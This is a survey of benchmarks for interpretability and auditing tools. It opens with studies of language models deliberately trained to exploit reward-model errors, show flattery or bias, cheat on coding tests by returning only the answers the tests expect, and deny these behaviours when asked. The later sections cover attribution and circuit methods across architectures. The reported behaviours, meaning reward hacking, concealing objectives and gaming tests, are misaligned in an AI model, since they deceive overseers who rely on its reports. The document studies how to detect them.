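Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early test in which four teams investigated one model. The model had learned to exploit fictional errors in reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. Three teams discovered this. The fourth team failed, and was the only one without access to the training data.

A researcher on the fastest team found the revealing training data in 90 minutes by searching SAE features. But searching the training data for text with a similar meaning worked equally well with the same prompt, so this success doesn't show that the SAE was necessary. The SAE did better when the search started from a recipe to which the model had oddly added chocolate. It turned up features about reward-model errors, while the text search found only other recipes.

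*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an investigation many times. The benchmark has 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a bias towards Russia's interests. The models learned each behaviour either from chat transcripts that display it or from synthetic documents that describe it. They were then trained, in one of two ways, not to admit the behaviour when asked. This gives four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total.

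The agent can always chat with the model, and 12 of the 13 configurations add a tool. Five of the tools are white-box, meaning that they use the model's internals:

- SAE features, with descriptions of what each one represents.
- Two kinds of steering, which add a direction to the model's activations and show how its answers change.
- The logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict.
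- Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations.

The agent finishes with up to ten guesses, and a language model judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on every model. Their measure resembles recall because a run can succeed with nine wrong guesses, a precision of only 0.1. Precision would be hard to score anyway because the original model has its own quirks, so some guesses marked wrong may be true.

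In the first published results, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time with chat alone and more than 50% of the time with either of the two best tools. Both are black-box tools, which send the model many varied prompts without examining its internals. Activation oracles were the best white-box tool, and SAEs and the logit lens helped less. Sheshadri and colleagues later found faulty data in one of their training methods, but black-box tools still outperformed white-box tools when they retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

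In the corrected results, the tools' success varied widely with how the models were trained. The tools averaged 51.3% success on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from transcripts. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

All of AuditBench's main results come from versions of one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues also planted the behaviours in a smaller Qwen model, but report only how strongly the resulting models show the behaviours and how often they confess. Both base models are transformers, so AuditBench can't show whether a tool works on other architectures.

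### Accurate evidence that doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by asking a language model whether the tool's output contained evidence of the behaviour. They found that tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate, and they call this the tool-to-agent gap.

They suggest three reasons. Agents often neglect a useful tool. They never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools also produce false leads. For example, steering a model towards honesty can make it claim faults it doesn't have. Finally, agents may fail to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but agents asked general questions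 about coding.

The gap exists partly because the judge of a tool's output is given the behaviour and only has to recognise evidence for it, while the agent has to identify the behaviour from countless possibilities. So a tool's output can be accurate even if an agent does poorly with it. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence. But Barez and colleagues also report that activation oracles have not given interpretability agents clear gains in practice, so the problem isn't unique to AuditBench.

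### A more detailed answer key

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours that allow a finer score. They trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled fields such as colour and horsepower. Each model follows a random rule that uses one to four of the fields. An agent sees ten of a model's decisions, with or without a tool's output, and must work out the rule and predict further decisions.

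Because they know the true fields, Zhong and colleagues can also calculate F1 for the fields in the agent's proposed rule. The table shows results for models that had no training in explaining their decisions:

| Information given to the agent | Correct predictions | F1 over fields |
|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 0.62 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 0.78 |
| Plus gradients | 77.9% | 0.74 |
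| Plus SAE features | 74.9% | 0.63 |
| Plus logit lens | 74.6% | 0.62 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3% | 0.60 |

Only gradients and relevance patching clearly helped. Gradients measure how sensitive the decision is to each field, and relevance patching refines the same idea. Zhong and colleagues also tested the tools' scores directly, without an agent. The two gradient methods separated fields in the rule from other fields with an AUROC above 0.79, while SAE scores were at chance, about 0.50. The problem with SAEs here was therefore the signal itself, not just the agent's use of it.

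Other models in the set learned to explain their decisions truthfully. For these, predictions based on the models' explanations were correct 81.8% of the time, compared with 79.4% for relevance patching and 73.0% for the ten decisions alone. Without the comparison with explanations, relevance patching would have seemed to reveal something hidden, even though asking the model would have given the same information.

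### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Planting a behaviour can also leave evidence that an ordinary model wouldn't contain. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models built on seven base models. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these differences into words, and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write.

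The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary". An agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat. It still identified the purpose for 82% without asking the models any questions.

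Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by making words about baking more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the trace's direction with the original model's. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

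A tool can therefore score well by detecting that a model was recently trained on a lot of text about one subject. That would be less useful for finding a behaviour that emerged from broad training. The method also requires a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, which an investigator may not have.

### The effect of the training method

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a tool's success depends on how researchers plant a behaviour. It used three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. The base models were OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters.

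The researchers planted each behaviour in seven ways. Six used preference pairs (a preferred and a rejected answer), chat transcripts or synthetic documents, each either alone or mixed equally with unrelated data. The seventh put the behaviour into less than 2.5% of the data for OLMo's original preference training, to imitate how a model might acquire it naturally. They adjusted the amount of training so that all seven versions showed the behaviour about equally often.

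The main tests covered activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers. The table shows logit lens results for the submarine behaviour in OLMo's final layer. The score is the average probability on words related to the behaviour when the lens reads the difference between the trained model and its original:

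| How the model learned the behaviour | How often it shows the behaviour | Logit lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Within the original preference training | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs, mixed with other data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs alone | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed with other data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Transcripts alone | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The highest score is 20 times the lowest. The model that mentions submarines most often has the lowest score, so the strength of the behaviour can't explain the range of scores. Szablewski and colleagues left out the two versions trained on documents because an investigator could often identify the behaviour from those versions' ordinary answers.

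Which training method produced the models that were easiest to interpret depended on the behaviour and the tool, although the version that used the original preference training was usually among the hardest for activation oracles and steering. Activation oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on average for the trained models, but only 16.3% for models that had learned the same behaviours from another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues tried SAEs only on Gemma, where the SAEs gave a signal above the noise level for just one of 12 models.

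Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order changed the scores only slightly, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the differences. However, most tools did poorly on the cake models anyway, which weakens this evidence.

The effect of mixing in unrelated data is disputed. Minder and colleagues found that even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones greatly weakened the traces. In eight comparisons on OLMo, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data lowered the success of activation oracles twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. The results may differ because mixing also weakened the planted beliefs in Minder and colleagues' experiment, most clearly in a Llama model, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour roughly constant.

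*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether uplift on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. The results above support that caution, since uplift doesn't reliably carry over even between two ways of planting the same behaviour.

### Damage from training

Fine-tuning can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models on the same rules using preference pairs. The new versions recovered much of the general ability that the originals had lost. The more a model's general knowledge and chat quality improved, the more the logit lens tended to help an agent recover its rule. Among 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the behaviours of those with better general knowledge were also easier to read with the logit lens (rank correlation 0.76).

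Interpretability tools don't always reveal more in models with better general ability. Wang and colleagues also trained medical models with planted biases about patients. For a racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in models with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but for a gender bias, it revealed less in models with better chat quality (−0.40). These are only correlations, but they are a good reason to measure general ability. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier projects and found that all measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but only four fully reported general knowledge and none fully reported chat quality.

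### Comparing architectures fairly

Suppose a tool leads to the right answer on 51% of transformers and 22% of Mamba models. Differences in training alone could explain this gap, since AuditBench found one of the same size between groups of models that all started from the same transformer and differed only in their training. Before attributing the gap to architecture, researchers would have to plant the same behaviours in both architectures with the same data and training method.

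Planting behaviours with only one training method isn't enough, because a method's effect can depend on the base model. Szablewski and colleagues found that training methods ranked similarly in OLMo and Gemma for the planted behaviour about Italian food, but substantially differently for the one about cakes. They describe this as a change of architecture, but both models are transformers and their original training also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture.

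It may also be impossible to match both the amount of training and the strength of the behaviour across models. When Szablewski and colleagues taught the cake facts with preference pairs alone, OLMo needed 2,688 examples to show the behaviour 28.5% of the time, while Gemma needed only 384 to reach 29.9% at the same learning rate. If both had been trained on the same amount of data, Gemma would probably have shown the behaviour more often, which could make it easier to investigate. Matching the behaviour instead means giving OLMo seven times as much fine-tuning, which could leave stronger traces. A comparison between a transformer and Mamba should therefore report results both with training matched and with behaviour matched. If the tool does better on the same architecture in both cases, and with several training methods, the difference is more likely to come from the architecture.

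## Does the accuracy of input attribution depend on architecture?

The measured accuracy of input attribution changes with architecture, sometimes dramatically, but few studies rule out other explanations for the change. Researchers compared precision and recall across architectures for input attribution before they did so for circuits or features. One advantage of input attribution is that a recurrent network and a transformer can read the same input despite having different components, so one list of important inputs can serve as the answer key for both.

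### What each method needs from the network

Gradient methods measure how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. The plainest version, often called saliency, uses the gradient itself. Integrated gradients, which EAP-IG applies to edges, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path

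Here F is the score for the predicted class. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and VarGrad takes their variance. These methods can miss important inputs when a network's units are saturated, meaning their outputs are so close to a limit that a small change in the input doesn't change them.

Class-activation methods such as Grad-CAM use the last grid of activations in a vision network. The grid has many channels, each showing where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds the channels up, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to image size. This assumes that each cell of the grid still describes the matching part of the image, and that the class score is roughly a weighted sum over the cells. Both assumptions are reasonable for a convolutional network that averages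 its last grid before classifying.

Attention methods only work on models that have attention weights. Attention rollout combines these weights across layers to trace how each image patch reaches the output. AttnLRP divides the output score among the inputs of each operation, layer by layer, using rules written for standard attention.

Perturbation methods such as occlusion, RISE and LIME change parts of the input and measure how the output changes. They can run on any network, but they assume the network responds sensibly to an altered input, such as a photograph with a grey square on it.

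### Time series with a planted signal

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested ten attribution methods on several architectures. Each synthetic example was a grid of 50 features by 50 time steps, filled with noise. They usually added 1 to certain cells for one class and subtracted 1 from them for the other. These cells formed a box in the middle, a box that moved between examples, or a narrow band of time steps or features. They created 70 datasets by varying the layout and the kind of noise.

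They trained two recurrent networks (an LSTM and a version of it with attention to other time steps), a temporal convolutional network (which slides its filters along the time axis), and a transformer. They reported results only for models with accuracy above 95%.

To score a method, they took its highest-scoring cells until these held a set share of the total attribution, and treated them as the reported cells. They then weighted every cell by its attribution:

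precision = attribution on reported signal cells / attribution on all reported cells

recall = attribution on reported signal cells / attribution on all signal cells

They repeated this for different shares and calculated the area under each curve. The weighting allows recall to be high even when a method misses most of the cells that carry the signal. Suppose there are ten such cells, and a method gives one of them a score of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. If it reports only the first cell, its weighted recall is 0.91, although it found only one of the ten.

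Architecture had the largest effect on precision and recall, and no attribution method was clearly better than the others. On the LSTM, replacing the cells that a method ranked highest reduced accuracy about as much as replacing random cells. Across architectures, the methods usually found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every feature within them, so recall over features was high and precision was low.

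Ismail and colleagues also trained an ordinary convolutional network that treated the grid as an image. Its gradients separated signal from noise on data where the temporal convolutional network's gradients did not. Both networks use convolutions, so knowing that a network is convolutional isn't enough to predict whether a method will work. The temporal network's maps also became readable when it received each handwritten digit as one long series instead of 28 parallel ones.

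Their proposed remedy scores time steps and features separately by how much masking each one changes the attribution map, then multiplies the two scores. For plain gradients on the temporal convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.33 to 0.40 with the middle box and from 0.23 to 0.34 with the moving box. These values are hard to judge because the comparison has no random baseline. A random ranking would have precision equal to the share of signal cells, which is above 35% for the normal boxes and below 10% for the small ones.

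### Did the networks use the planted signal?

The ground truth in this study identifies the cells that carry signal in the data, which are not necessarily the cells the model uses. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not need every signal cell. When the noise is independent and Gaussian, the sum of n signal cells has a mean of n or −n and a standard deviation of √n. A network that uses only the sign of this sum is right with probability Φ(√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so three cells are enough for 96% accuracy.

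A normal box has more than 875 cells, so a network could pass the 95% threshold by using fewer than 1 in 290 of them. A perfect attribution for that network would leave nearly the whole box unhighlighted. Trained networks probably use many more cells, but the number could differ between architectures. If an LSTM relied mainly on the last few time steps of the box, even a perfect method would highlight only those steps.

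Precision is better evidence, since cells of pure noise usually don't help the network make predictions. But in some of the datasets, each feature's noise carries over from one time step to the next, so the value just before the box helps predict the noise inside it. A network could subtract that predicted noise to detect the signal more easily, and it would then be using a cell marked irrelevant in the key. The study shows that attributions match the planted signal better on some architectures than on others, but not how much of the difference comes from errors in the attribution methods.

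### Recurrent networks with known weights

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) avoided this problem by setting the weights of four LSTMs by hand. One checks whether a string has more a's than b's. Two detect whether it contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an a with a b anywhere after it. The last predicts which closing bracket should come next. Hao tested occlusion, saliency, gradient × input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network.

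All five methods failed on at least some of the networks. Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave exactly the expected results on the counting task. On the bracket network, LRP found the matching bracket, but the three gradient methods returned only zeros because the network's units were saturated.

The two networks that detect letter pairs are especially useful for thinking about architecture. Both are LSTMs and they give the same answer for every string, but one keeps counters while the other moves through the states of a finite automaton. Hao removed letters from 100 strings, starting with the highest-scoring letter each time, until none of the pairs was left. The table shows how much of the string this took, so lower is better:

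| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 48% | 95% |
| Occlusion | 62% | 53% |
| LRP | 64% | 96% |
| Gradient × input | 66% | 96% |
| Saliency | 98% | 96% |
| Random order | 96% | 96% |
| Best possible | 43% | 43% |

The score for integrated gradients fell from nearly the best possible to chance, even though the architecture and the answers stayed the same. A difference in scores between one LSTM and one transformer could therefore come from the algorithms the two networks happened to learn.

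Small changes to a single network can also affect attribution. As Hao moved the gates of the counting network closer to saturation, the network's accuracy rose from 90% to 100%. Over the same range, the share of strings on which LRP assigned zero relevance to the letters of a balanced opening section, such as "aabb", rose from 0.2% to 99.8%.

Knowing a network's weights doesn't settle how to divide credit among its inputs, however. For the string "aacb", Hao expected a method to highlight both a's and the b. Removing either a leaves the other to pair with the b, so occlusion gives both a's a score of zero on the counter network. Those scores correctly describe the effect of removing one letter. The result on the automaton network is harder to defend, because saliency, gradient × input and LRP highlighted only the last letter.

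### Testing the tests

For most networks, the correct attributions are unknown, so researchers often judge attributions by changing pixels and measuring how the output changes. Zhang and colleagues, who built the hand-set networks in AttributionLab, checked three of these tests. Insertion adds pixels in order of their attribution, and deletion removes them in that order. Sensitivity-N checks whether the summed attributions of a group of pixels track the effect of removing the group.

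Because they knew which pixels mattered, they could also rank attribution methods by F1. They calculated precision and recall without a threshold, where aⱼ is a pixel's attribution and gⱼ is its true value:

precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ|

recall = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|

Unlike the weighted recall used for the time series, this recall falls when a method gives important pixels low scores. The table shows how well each test's ranking of the methods agreed with the ranking by F1 for pixels that support the prediction (Spearman correlation):

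| Test | Network disturbed by unfamiliar colours | Network that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

In the disturbed network, any colour the network was not designed for activates extra channels with random connections to the part that counts pixels. This imitates how a trained network can behave on unusual inputs, which pixel-changing tests routinely create. On this network, the insertion test gave almost no indication of which methods found the right pixels.

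This result suggests that comparisons between architectures could be misleading. If a convolutional network and a transformer react differently to masked images, the same test could rank methods differently on each, even if the methods' true accuracy were the same on both. Zhang and colleagues studied only convolutional networks and MLPs, so their results don't show how large this effect is for transformers.

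Whether a method works can also depend on its settings. Integrated gradients had an F1 score above 0.5 when its baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey, but below 0.5 when the baseline was the usual black.

### Thirteen methods on eight vision networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on 1,000 photographs, using one convolutional network (ResNet-50) and seven vision transformers, some of which include convolutions. In ViT-B/16, every patch of the image can attend to every other patch. Swin-B limits attention to small windows, and EfficientViT uses linear attention, which takes less compute.

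The two attention methods, Rollout and AttnLRP, ran on only one of the eight networks, ViT-B/16. Rollout needs a special token that collects information for the classification, and the other transformers don't have one. AttnLRP has no rules for the kinds of attention those transformers use.

To compare the other 11 methods, Nishankar and colleagues mainly measured whether attributions fell on the labelled object. The pointing game counts a success if the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box drawn around the object. A stricter score is the share of all attribution that falls within the object's exact outline. Each cell in the table gives the box score, then the outline score:

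| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| Saliency | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
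| Random | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 |

Ranked by box score, Grad-CAM tied for first on ResNet-50 but came last of the 11 methods on EfficientViT-B2. Its variant Grad-CAM++ tied for third on ResNet-50, came last on ViT-B/16 and tied for first on Swin-B.

The box score is a poor measure of success because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and a method that favours the centre of every photograph can score close to 1. Grad-CAM had a perfect box score on three networks, but only 51% to 60% of its attribution fell within the outline. VarGrad's outline score matched or beat Grad-CAM's on five of the eight networks.

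Across all pairs of networks, the rankings by box score had an average correlation of 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48). Nishankar and colleagues conclude that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers. This is correct, but a few methods can cause most of the change in rankings. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 is 0.17 for all 11 methods, but it rises to 0.87 when calculated from the published scores without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Leaving out the same two methods raises the correlation between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 only from 0.48 to 0.65, so other methods also change rank between those two networks.

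The two class-activation methods assume that each cell of a model's last grid describes the matching part of the image, which is not true of some transformers. In EfficientViT, linear attention mixes information from the whole image into every cell, so the assumption may not hold. In a check on 20 images, activity varied about half as much across EfficientViT's last grid as across Swin-B's.

Another weakness of Grad-CAM++ is that it divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when the class score depends on all patches at once. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much its maps change when the image changes slightly. On ViT-B/16, this instability was 17.2 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.9 for Grad-CAM, while on Swin-B it was about 0.2 for both. But when they repeated the test on 100 images with different code and a different way of choosing the layer, Grad-CAM's instability on ViT-B/16 was only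 0.27. Some apparent effects of architecture may therefore come from the implementation.

The networks also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters. Nishankar and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of model capacity, and they limit their conclusions to which methods fail where.

### An object's location is not the model's evidence

Neither score in the table measures whether an attribution is correct. A network may rely on the background, as the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow did. If a transformer relied on it more than ResNet-50 does, a perfect method would put less attribution on the object and get a lower score on the transformer.

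Comparing methods on one network removes this difference between models. For the same predictions on EfficientViT-B2, VarGrad puts 57% of its attribution on the object and Grad-CAM puts 27%. The flat grid is a good reason to suspect Grad-CAM, but the scores alone can't show which method is right.

Nishankar and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the object's location. They changed random groups of pixels and correlated the effect on the output with the pixels' attributions. The average correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, with no significant difference between methods (p = 0.57). They changed only 224 of the 50,176 pixel positions at a time, which may be too few to affect the output much.

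Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, found a safer way to use object locations. They pasted objects such as dogs into scenes such as bedrooms, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91% to 10%, while the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. An accurate method should therefore give the object more attribution in the object network than in the scene network. This ground truth is only relative, but it is based on how the trained models behave, and researchers could train the same pair of networks in each architecture.

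### Answer keys from interventions

Removing part of an input can also provide ground truth for each network separately. *FunnyBirds* (2023) introduced a dataset of 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. To find how much the beak matters, researchers generate the same image without it and measure how far the network's output drops. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce an unusual input. The correct attribution can differ between, for example, a convolutional network that relies on the beak and a transformer that relies on the tail. *FunnyBirds* reports results for 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. A summary by its authors in Computer Vision News (2023) says that the ranking of methods may change between networks, and recommends testing on several.

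Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) applied the idea to ordinary photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They deleted one patch at a time, then compared how the patches ranked by drop in output with how they ranked by attribution. Ranks make networks easier to compare because a network gains no advantage from having larger outputs. They first fine-tuned each network on images, half of which had a random patch missing, so that images with blank patches would resemble its training data.

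On images missing the patch whose removal did the most damage, this fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42% to 54% for ResNet-50 and from 58% to 65% for ViT-B/16. It raised accuracy on complete images by only about one percentage point for each. Unfamiliar blank patches may therefore have distorted ResNet-50's output more than ViT-B/16's, which would bias a comparison without fine-tuning. But fine-tuning may also teach a network to use more of the image, so the scores apply to the fine-tuned network, not the original.

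Hesse and colleagues tested 23 attribution methods and found that attribution quality changed consistently as they varied the network's design. Many of their comparisons used versions of ResNet-50, which let them change individual design choices. These comparisons provide better evidence that design affects attribution quality than comparisons of unrelated models would, but less evidence about how convolutional networks and transformers differ.

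In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended intervention-based keys to three other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, and turned each silhouette's outline into a time series of distances from its centre. For tabular data, they used three numbers that determine a yes-or-no label. They scaled the attributions and the true importances to add up to 1, then added up the smaller of the two values for each input, so 1 means a perfect match:

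| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | Not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | Not tested | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | Not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by changing groups of inputs. Each kind of data had its own type of model, so the differences between columns can't be attributed to architecture. The results also depend on the choice of score. On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity but an AUROC-style score of 0.93, while gradients scored 0.50, which is chance level. LIME's AUROC-style score was high largely because LIME first divides the image into regions, which separates the bird from the blank background.

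### When the key and the method use the same formula

The near-perfect score for gradients on tabular data comes mostly from how Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined the ground truth. They couldn't remove a number from a table, so they lowered it by 0.01 and measured the change in the output. For such a small step, the change is almost exactly 0.01 times the gradient.

Suppose a model returns x₁² + x₂, and both inputs are 0.9. Lowering x₁ by 0.01 reduces the output by 0.0179, and lowering x₂ by the same amount reduces it by 0.01, so the key assigns them 64% and 36% of the importance. The gradients are 1.8 and 1, which give the same shares. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives x₁ 0.81 and x₂ 0.9, or 47% and 53%, so its similarity to the key is only 0.83. Both answers are correct, because gradients show how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input, while integrated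 gradients shows how much each input contributed to raising the output from zero.

The same problem can affect the tests on photographs. An occlusion method that deletes the same patches as Hesse and colleagues and fills them the same way would get a perfect score by definition. These keys are still correct about the effect they measure, and they can be used to test how well a method that needs less compute estimates it. But when methods define importance differently, their ranking partly reflects how close each definition is to the one used in the key.

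This can make a method seem to work on every architecture. Gradients would match the tabular key on almost any smooth network, even if they revealed nothing else about how it works. To test whether a method's accuracy carries over, researchers should score it against an intervention it doesn't use, such as removing several parts of the input at once.

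## Do circuit and feature methods work equally well across language-model architectures?

Researchers have run circuit and feature methods on many transformers and a few state-space models, but nobody knows whether the methods are equally accurate on all of them. No published study appears to have measured how well circuit methods recover the same known circuit in two architectures.

Existing studies mostly check that a method runs and finds components that affect behaviour, or measure how similar two models' circuits or features are. Neither approach measures the method's precision or recall. A method that misses the same kinds of components in both models could make their circuits look alike, and a perfect method could find different circuits because the models really differ.

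### Rankings across transformers

Mueller and colleagues compared circuit methods on four transformers in their benchmark, MIB. The table shows the methods' CMD scores on IOI. CMD measures how far the behaviour of a method's circuits is from that of the full model across a range of circuit sizes, so lower scores are better.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
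| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| EAP (counterfactual ablation) | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| EAP (mean ablation) | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
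| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | Not run |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Another version of these results gives slightly different figures for GPT-2 Small, including the 0.42 for information flow routes quoted earlier.

The methods rank in mostly the same order across models. For the seven methods with scores on all four models, the rank correlation between any two models is at least 0.84, and both versions of EAP-IG score 0.04 or better on every model (lower is better). But GPT-2 Small is a poor model for choosing among the leading methods, because exact patching, counterfactual EAP and both versions of EAP-IG all score 0.02 or 0.03 on it. On Qwen-2.5, the same four methods range from 0.01 to 0.49.

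Information flow routes did worse than random scores on Llama-3.1. Llama's architecture can't fully explain this, because the method scored 0.18 on arithmetic and 0.40 on simple multiple-choice questions in the same model. EAP-IG's lead also depends on the task. On difficult science questions in Llama-3.1, its activation version scored 0.37 and counterfactual EAP scored 0.18.

The models also differ in training, size (from about 117 million to 8 billion parameters) and task accuracy. GPT-2 Small gets 92% of the benchmark's IOI prompts right, while Llama-3.1 gets 69%. The table therefore shows how faithfulness varies between models, but can't isolate the effect of architecture. It also doesn't measure how well the methods recover a known circuit, because the benchmark's only known circuit is in a semi-synthetic transformer.

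Methods for locating variables also rank consistently across these two models, at least on easy science questions. For the position of the correct answer, DAS ranked first in Llama-3.1 (74%) and SAE features (55%) ranked below raw dimensions, the same order as in Gemma-2. The order for the answer itself was also the same in both models. These scores don't measure recovery of a known ground truth either.

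### EAP-IG on six model families

CircuitKIT includes 13 discovery methods. Its developers have tested six of them across the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2 Small. In their broadest test, Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on six model families, changing only the model's name in the code:

| Model | IOI, patching | IOI, zero ablation | IOI, stability | Greater-Than, zero ablation |
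|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The patching and zero-ablation scores measure faithfulness, as in the earlier CircuitKIT test. Stability is the average Jaccard index between circuits from three samples of the data.

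Each circuit keeps about 70% of the components, so even random circuits would overlap substantially. Two random selections of that size would share 49% of all components and together cover 91%, for a Jaccard index of about 0.54. EAP-IG's stability score of 0.80 is clearly above chance, but it is weaker evidence of consistency than the same score would be for a small circuit.

The patching scores differ little between families, but the zero-ablation scores for IOI range from 0.24 to 1.00. Gemma's low score doesn't seem to be a general property of its architecture, because the same model scores 0.86 on Greater-Than.

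Seth and colleagues showed that EAP-IG runs on six model families and finds large circuits that preserve behaviour under patching. They compared circuits with published attention heads only in GPT-2 Small, so they didn't measure how well the method recovers known heads in the other families. They also tested only one method, so their results don't show whether another would work better on some families.

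Even an accurate method may find different circuits in different families. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines how transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. In the Qwen family, a few attention heads consistently write the relevant signal. In other families, the information appears much earlier and is spread over more components. This result is about how similar the models are, and it means a circuit from one family can't serve as ground truth for another.

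### Grouped-query and multi-head attention

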